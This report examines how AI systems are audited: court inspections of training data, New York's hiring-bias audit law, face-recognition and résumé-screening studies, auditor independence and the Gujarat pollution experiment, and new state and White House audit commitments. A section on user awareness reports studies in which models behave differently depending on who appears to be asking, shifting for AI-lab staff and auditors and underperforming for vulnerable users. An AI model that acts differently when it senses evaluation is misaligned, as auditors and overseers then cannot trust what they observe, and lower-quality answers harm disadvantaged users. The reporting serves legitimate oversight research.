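For the New York inspection, OpenAI set up two virtual machines (simulated computers) for the searches. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024) reports that OpenAI's engineers erased all the search data on one of them on 14 November, after the newspapers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November. The newspapers' lawyers said that the deletion was accidental and that they had lost a week's worth of results, according to Karpan's *NYT To OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure or file names, according to Futurism's *File Error*. Without those, it is hard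 to tell which dataset a matching article came from.

The engineers deleted the inspectors' work but not the training data, so the inspectors could repeat the work. But the terms had kept that work on machines OpenAI controlled and severely limited what anyone could take out of the room. An audit agreement could prevent such a loss by requiring a backup that the developer's staff can't delete.

A more serious dispute followed in July 2026, when the newspapers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. In ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), one of the newspapers' lawyers accuses the company of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search its training data and chat logs for copyrighted material. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the newspapers also accuse it of deleting chat logs and hiding search tools it already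 had. These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, the inspectors spent weeks on searches that OpenAI could have made much easier.

The public has learned little about the data from the inspection, because the order makes both the data and any notes about it confidential. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, but this number comes from their claim rather than from the inspection. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

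The relevant data was also held in more than one place. A second *Stipulation and Order* (2025) covers data held by Microsoft that was used for post-training, the stages after pretraining. An inspector with access only to OpenAI's files could have missed this data even after a perfect search.

Other cases have used variations of these terms. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data* (2025), Anthropic agreed to show its source code as well as its training data. In the California authors' case, the court went further and ordered OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset under a secret security protocol, as Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains. For ChatGPT's conversation logs, MLex reports that OpenAI and the news outlets agreed on keyword counts that don't identify any chat or user.

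### The AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Office can inspect a general-purpose model without a lawsuit. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that the developer has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Stan notes that a developer can be fined for refusing such a request, even if the model meets every other requirement.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

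In principle, these powers could extend to every kind of access that Casper and colleagues list. But Article 92 doesn't mention training data, so the AI Office would probably have to request it under Article 91. The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems such as the hiring tool. Article 74 gives national regulators access to the training data where they need it, although the EU has postponed the vendor's own duties. The clerk and the novelist can't use any of these powers themselves and can only complain to an authority, which may not act.

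### Testing without permission

Researchers can also test a public product without asking the developer, and many do, but they take a legal risk. The developer's terms of service may forbid some tests, and the developer can close the accounts of people who run them. In the United States, researchers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation.

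That worry has eased somewhat. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles wouldn't commit a crime under the Act just by breaking the sites' terms of service. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a test for bias. Companies can also still close an account or sue for breach of contract.

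Brundage and colleagues recommend a *safe harbour*, which is legal protection for people who do research or audits in good faith. It would cover only those who follow established good practice, and would be narrow enough that someone is still liable if a test causes harm. To be of much use, it would also have to stop developers from closing researchers' accounts. Even then, it would protect only tests of the product and wouldn't give anyone a right to see the training records.

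### Is deep access too dangerous?

Developers' main objection to deeper access is the risk of leaks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives developers strong reason to guard its weights. Stolen weights could also help criminals or hostile states. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two leading companies that have had AI research secrets stolen.

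Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do their work without the weights leaving the developer's servers. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. They concede that without outside legal rules, a company may find it harder to enforce its security rules on visiting auditors than on its own staff.

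OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to show their training data to lawyers who were suing them, so they could presumably show it to a neutral auditor on similar terms. Their trade secrets are a good reason for a locked room and a non-disclosure agreement, but hardly for refusing access altogether. The weights are riskier to share, because a thief with a copy could run the model straight away, so they should stay on the developer's servers.

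### Documents and people

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

The New York Times case gives him some support. Even after their hours in the secure room, the newspapers base their accusation about hidden search tools partly on a deposition, in which an OpenAI employee answered their lawyers' questions under oath. They say the answers contradicted the company's earlier claims. In the hiring case, too, a short conversation with the product manager might have led the auditor to the line about career gaps sooner than searching every file.

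But Chiodo's comparison is exaggerated. An auditor who has only interviews has to take people at their word, as at level 1. The product manager might have forgotten the line or preferred not to mention it, but the old instruction sheet would still show it. Staff can tell an auditor which ten of the million documents matter, and she can use those documents to check what the staff told her. Anthropic's proposal to embed outside evaluators in the company would give them plenty of contact with staff, but it would put their independence at some risk.

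Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors can't check work that none of them understands. For example, an expert in neural networks might accept the hiring tool's label file without question, but someone who has managed labelling contractors would know to ask whether the labelling instructions changed halfway through.

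## What have outside audits of deployed systems found?

Few auditors of deployed systems have worked in a team like that or seen many of a company's records. Most have compared how a system treats different groups of people, which requires only its outputs. New York City began requiring such comparisons for hiring tools in July 2023, when its Local Law 144 took effect. It was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems.

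### New York's impact ratio

The law applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the employer's duties, which are to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. The rule that DCWP (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, adopted that April tells the auditor what to calculate. She works out the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then compares it with the group that does best:

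impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool passes 140 of 500 women and 200 of 500 men. The selection rates are 28% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70. Under the *four-fifths guideline*, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. The city allows a ratio of 0.70 as long as the employer publishes it.

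If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio of interview rates is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

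An impact ratio also doesn't show whether a gap came from old hiring decisions in the training data, a filter that removed part-time workers or, as with the fictional résumé tool, the labelling instructions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. But auditors often couldn't get the training data, because employers mostly rent their tools from vendors and the law places no duties on vendors.

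### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary applicant could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything. In all, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

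The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers with missing audits were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers can therefore use the same tool when only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit might mean a violation or that there was nothing to audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

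Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that uses the published ratio as evidence could cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

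### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of these audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.80. This does not necessarily mean the results were worse than in the earlier study, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and a single low one is enough to count. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

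The bigger problem was missing data. Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and in 83% of the audits some hadn't. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

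Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate falls to 36 ÷ 150, or 24%, and the ratio to 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio rises to 1.43. On extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80, though that is a worst case and not an estimate. The figure was 28% on the milder assumption that the missing applicants were distributed like the others. The published ratios are therefore less certain than they look.

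Some of the audits gave almost no information about the tool in use. An auditor without enough data on real applicants may use test data, and one auditor used scores from a random number generator. An auditor may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Several employers that used the same vendor's tools appear to have posted results from the same analysis. One auditor issued verdicts of "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing verdict.

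### An audit of the enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

The department depended on complaints and had received very few, partly through its own fault. According to DLA Piper, the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. Even with a working hotline, most applicants wouldn't know they had anything to complain about. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department admitted it had little technical expertise but did not consistently ask the city's technology office to help decide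 whether the law covered a tool.

Of these audits, only the Comptroller's had access to an organisation's internal work, and it produced the clearest finding. But that organisation was the regulator, so the audit provides no evidence about how any vendor trained its tool.

### pymetrics: an audit with the company's help

One vendor, the start-up pymetrics, let outsiders look at its code before the law took effect. Pymetrics had job applicants play short computer games that measured traits such as attention and attitude to risk. It trained a separate model for each client on how the client's successful employees played, and it was supposed to release a model only if the impact ratios on a test group satisfied the four-fifths guideline. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University describe their audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021).

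The auditors had the source code, internal documents and data to test the code with. They checked whether the code applied the four-fifths test correctly, whether the models used applicants' race or sex directly, and whether a careless or dishonest employee could get a biased model past the test. The company passed. This is a stronger result than a good impact ratio, because the auditors checked the procedure that every new model went through, not just one model's results.

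Critics objected that the question was too narrow. The auditors didn't examine whether people who do well in the games do well in the job, or whether the games put disabled or older applicants at a disadvantage. A model that chose people at random would pass the four-fifths test and be useless to everybody. Passing on a test group also doesn't guarantee fair results among a particular client's applicants. (The company also paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there.)

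### Gender Shades: an audit without permission

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They didn't ask the companies for code. Existing collections of test photos were mostly of light-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each one by sex and skin type. The products' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

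In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photos and added two companies that the original study had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

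Amazon and Kairos serve as a rough comparison group. If the whole industry had been improving, their error rates should also have been low by 2018. Instead, they were about as high as the named companies' rates had been a year earlier, which suggests that publishing the results led the named companies to improve. But those companies knew which kind of photo the researchers would use, so they may have improved more on this test than on other faces.

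Buolamwini and Gebru could not see what any of the products had been trained on. Information about training data came from Microsoft, which announced that it had expanded its data and cut the errors.

### Language models that read résumés

Both audits are now dated. pymetrics trained small models for a single purpose, whereas an employer today can paste résumés into a general language model. Researchers test such models by giving them the same résumé under different names.

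In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 artificial résumés. The models tended to give women higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men lower scores. The gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by around 1 to 3 percentage points.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models choosing candidates to interview looked fair when a simple prompt warned against bias. When the researchers made the task more realistic by adding a real company's description of itself and telling the models to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning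 showed no sign of these preferences.

The two studies' results for Black men conflict. The direction of bias seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so I would not expect one answer to hold for all language models. An auditor therefore has to test the exact prompt template that the employer uses. Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gap to below 2.5 points by finding and neutralising the model's internal representations of race and sex. This method requires access to the model's weights, and it doesn't reveal which training data caused the bias.

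A New York bias audit could miss other kinds of unfairness. Jiannan Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that models favour résumés they wrote themselves. In simulations, candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. An impact ratio for race or sex would not reveal this unless one group used the employer's model more than another.

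All of these studies tested models rather than an employer's working system, with its thresholds and recruiters. The companies have since replaced most of the models.

### Outside assessments of the leading models

Assessments of the most capable models have mostly been about danger rather than discrimination. Assessors have tested, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it deceives its users. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Readers often can't tell from these sources under what conditions a test took place, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

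Outside audits of deployed systems hardly cover training data. Even the best current assessments reach only Brundage and colleagues' level 1, which doesn't include samples of the data. When the non-profit METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, some of them about training. This was more access than assessors usually get, but METR had to take the answers on trust.

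The main exception came from outside this kind of assessment, in Thiel's search of the public LAION-5B dataset.

### Does the model know who is asking?

Testing a model through its outputs requires assuming that other users would get similar outputs. The Transluce experiment of August 2026 casts some doubt on this, because it found that people at AI labs got more cautious answers. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people at the same organisations, 70 celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. For each identity, the model received the user's email address and a short note about their job.

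With the well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded answers slightly more harshly. These shifts are tiny, but some individuals produced much larger ones. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident that it would act as it said it would, and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

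The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction. That result matters more to auditors, because few of them are famous and many have an email address at a known safety organisation.

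If a model changes its behaviour based on who the user is, auditors could partly get around this by using ordinary-looking accounts, but it is harder to notice when they need to. Some older models mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning (GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases). The newest GPT and Claude models do so in under 3% of cases but still change their behaviour. Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem. Chiodo would sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, but Steinhardt objects that auditors can't anticipate new problems that way.

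Zhong and colleagues saw nothing obviously harmful in their narrow set of tasks, but the differences could matter more for some users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested three language models and found that they answered less accurately and refused more often when users seemed to have weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States. A well-educated auditor in California who tests only as herself would never see those responses.

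### What made companies change?

Bad publicity has the best record of getting organizations to act on audit findings. After *Gender Shades* named three companies, all three released better products within about a year, although no law required them to. LAION withdrew its dataset over Thiel's findings, but it was also under pressure because the images were illegal. Companies took longer to pull back from facial recognition more broadly. In June 2020, IBM left the general market for it and Amazon suspended sales to the police, but this was during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so these decisions can't be credited to the audits alone.

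Local Law 144 also changed what employers did, though not always as the city intended. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Another employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, then took it down and didn't reply when the researchers asked why. There is no good evidence on whether the law made any tool fairer, because nobody knows which tools are in use.

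The Comptroller's audit put pressure on the city's department, which agreed to most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints. The department now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

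Federal pressure, by contrast, is easing. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, is shifting its attention away from rules and tools that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Impact ratios measure this kind of discrimination. The agency also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines behind the four-fifths figure in November 2026, the National Law Review reports. If the city fines employers for missing audits while the EEOC focuses less on low ratios, employers will have less reason to hide a bad result, although rejected applicants could still sue over it.

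## Can auditors be independent of the companies they audit?

New York's employers, or the vendors they rent tools from, choose and pay the auditors who calculate their impact ratios. Developers of the leading AI models mostly choose their outside assessors too. The audited company usually sets the scope of the audit and has a say in what the auditor publishes.

The resulting conflict of interest can exist without a bribe, because an auditor who wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient. A company that expects a bad result can also look for an auditor known for leniency. Concern for its reputation should make an auditor stricter, since readers will ignore a firm that approves everything. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because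 it signed off on Enron's books. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from signing.

A company that controls an audit's scope can get a misleading report from an honest auditor. The vendor of the fictional hiring tool could ask for impact ratios and leave its labelling instructions out of the contract. Every number in the report might be right, but nobody would learn about the line on career gaps in those instructions. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that customers may mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, also questions the objectivity of auditors who helped design the controls they are checking.

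### Pollution audits in Gujarat

How much these conflicts distort audits is hard to measure, because outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, were able to measure it in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator.

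The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports. Yet factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around $800. Some auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

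The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called *back-checks*.
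- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made back-checks at some of the factories under the old system, without the auditors' knowledge. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% did. The auditors had placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. They seem to have made up readings low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

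Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors signing up.

The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories probably cut the most because an honest report put them at much greater risk of punishment. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For factories less than 50% over the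 limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and still report falsely if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't assigned at random. The researchers also warn that the experiment lasted only two years and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

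### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Gujarat already certified auditors and limited how long they could keep a client, but they still filed false reports on a large scale. Auditors reported much more truthfully when factories stopped choosing and paying them and somebody checked their work. This is a reason to doubt that licensing AI auditors would achieve much by itself.

Back-checks would suit some AI audits well. A second auditor could recalculate an impact ratio from the same data, or repeat a search for pirated novels if the developer had kept the files and published their hashes. She would also need the same version of the model, since developers often replace a model within months. But if two auditors disagree about whether a company's safety controls are "adequate," neither is necessarily careless or dishonest. The engineers in Gujarat could compare their readings with a legal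 limit in milligrams, but most questions about AI safety have no such limit.

Client control over the scope of an audit is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat's rules fixed what the auditor had to measure and the format of the report, so a factory couldn't limit the audit to its cleanest pipe. Paying AI auditors from a pool would remove a reason to please the client, but it wouldn't help much if the client could still keep the auditor away from its training records.

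Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and few outsiders are qualified to audit them, whereas 42 audit firms worked with the 473 factories in the first year of the experiment. Random assignment does little good if there are only two or three auditors to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books, and an auditor would need a lot of time to understand how a large AI company trains its models.

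The history of credit ratings suggests that a small market isn't enough to keep auditors honest, though it might help by making it easier for readers to keep track of which ones are reliable. A few large agencies dominate the ratings business, and the companies whose debt they rate usually pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared one of these agencies with another that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

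### Fees, rotation and cooling-off periods

To copy Gujarat's method, a regulator would appoint each AI developer's auditor and pay it from a pooled levy on developers. Cost shouldn't be a serious objection, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. But there was no established system to copy in 2013, when Duflo and colleagues said that the audited party hired its auditor directly in every market they knew of.

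*Rotation* means that a company must change auditors after a fixed period. A new auditor has less loyalty to the client, and the old one may work more carefully if a successor will look at the same files. But the new auditor spends the first months learning what the old one already knew. When Congress reformed the auditing of public companies in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation. Congress required individual lead partners to rotate, but not audit firms. The EU requires most public companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years.

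*Cooling-off periods* deal with people who move between auditors and clients. Under the 2002 law, an accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. AI audits need a similar rule that covers moves in both directions, because an evaluator who hopes to join an AI company may avoid offending it, and a former employee may end up auditing a training process she helped design.

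### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

*Accreditation* is a formal check that an auditor is competent and impartial. For AI, the main standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, such as what their auditors have to know about AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A national accreditation body checks whether the certifying firm meets the ISO/IEC 42006 requirements.

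The standard builds on general rules for certification firms, which bar people who advised a company on its management system from auditing that system for the next two years. But the company still chooses and pays the firm that certifies it. The certificate also concerns how the company is organised, so a developer could hold one even if it had trained a model on pirated novels.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation created by the 2002 law, is a stronger check on accountants in the United States. It decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Its inspectors re-examine the files of selected audits, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated selected readings. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies, so it doesn't depend on fees that auditors could withhold. No comparable body inspects the work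 of AI auditors in the United States.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most capable models. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

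Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a step beyond laws in California and New York, which rely on what developers report about themselves. But the developer still hires the auditor, so the step is smaller than it sounds. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act. Complying largely means writing and following a "frontier AI framework", so the auditor will partly be checking the company against its own rules. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the framework's topics, which include catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. It doesn't mention the origin of training data, so the novelist would probably learn nothing about her books from such an audit.

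The Act sets rules for what auditors can see and how developers keep and publish the results. Before the governor signed it, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* said that developers would publish redacted versions of the audit reports. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to need an audit, $3 million is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution mainly where they faced closure, so penalties this small may not make AI developers act on a bad report, though publicity might do more.

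California has two new laws on auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will set standards for "independent verification organizations", as such auditors are called there. AB 1405 creates a state register and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 doesn't license anybody yet. It directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. (The Coalition advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, so it isn't a neutral observer.)

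A register is useful if the state removes bad auditors from it, but someone has to detect them first. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to remove auditors, and it achieved little with that power before the back-checks began. California's working groups could write back-checks and independence rules into their standards. Without them, registered auditors will face the same pressures as unregistered ones.

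### Who would license evaluators nationally?

No federal law requires AI developers to be audited, and proposals in Congress differ on who should check them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a part on independent verification. The FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

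The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes a wider range of options. The government could support a market of private assessors who certify models, create a single independent body to test them, or have its own agency approve systems before release. The Center warns that a badly designed assessment process could protect AI companies more than the public.

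Private assessors would need a licensing body that can remove them, and probably someone other than the developer to appoint them. A government agency would avoid the problem of fees, because the company would neither choose nor pay it, but the agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff. New York City's experience is discouraging, since the department that enforces its hiring law admitted it had little technical expertise.

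### The White House accord

The leading companies have meanwhile promised to hire auditors voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
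2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

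It also had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

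The order of the deadlines is odd because a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check it against. Until those standards exist, the auditor has no agreed criteria and can't carry out an audit as ISO defines it. The standards are also internal, so each company could choose ones it already meets.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties with the client before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent reviews of their work. Her objection is sound, even though Schellman would probably gain customers from such rules.

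The board committee could help if it also hired the auditor. At American public companies, a board committee already has to hire the financial auditor, so that managers can't dismiss one who reports bad news. The directors still work for the company, but they have less reason than its managers to hide a fault in a model that is about to go on sale.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks before the accord, on 12 September, Amodei had proposed closer oversight. In an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, he suggested placing outside evaluators inside each company to confirm that the slowdown was real. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but it couldn't redact a finding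 just because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

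The Gujarat experiment is only partly reassuring about this danger. The audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly once their income no longer depended on the factory, so any ties they had to their clients didn't prevent the improvement. But they spent only about three days a year at each factory. An evaluator who works closely with the same engineers for two years may go easy on them even if somebody else pays her.

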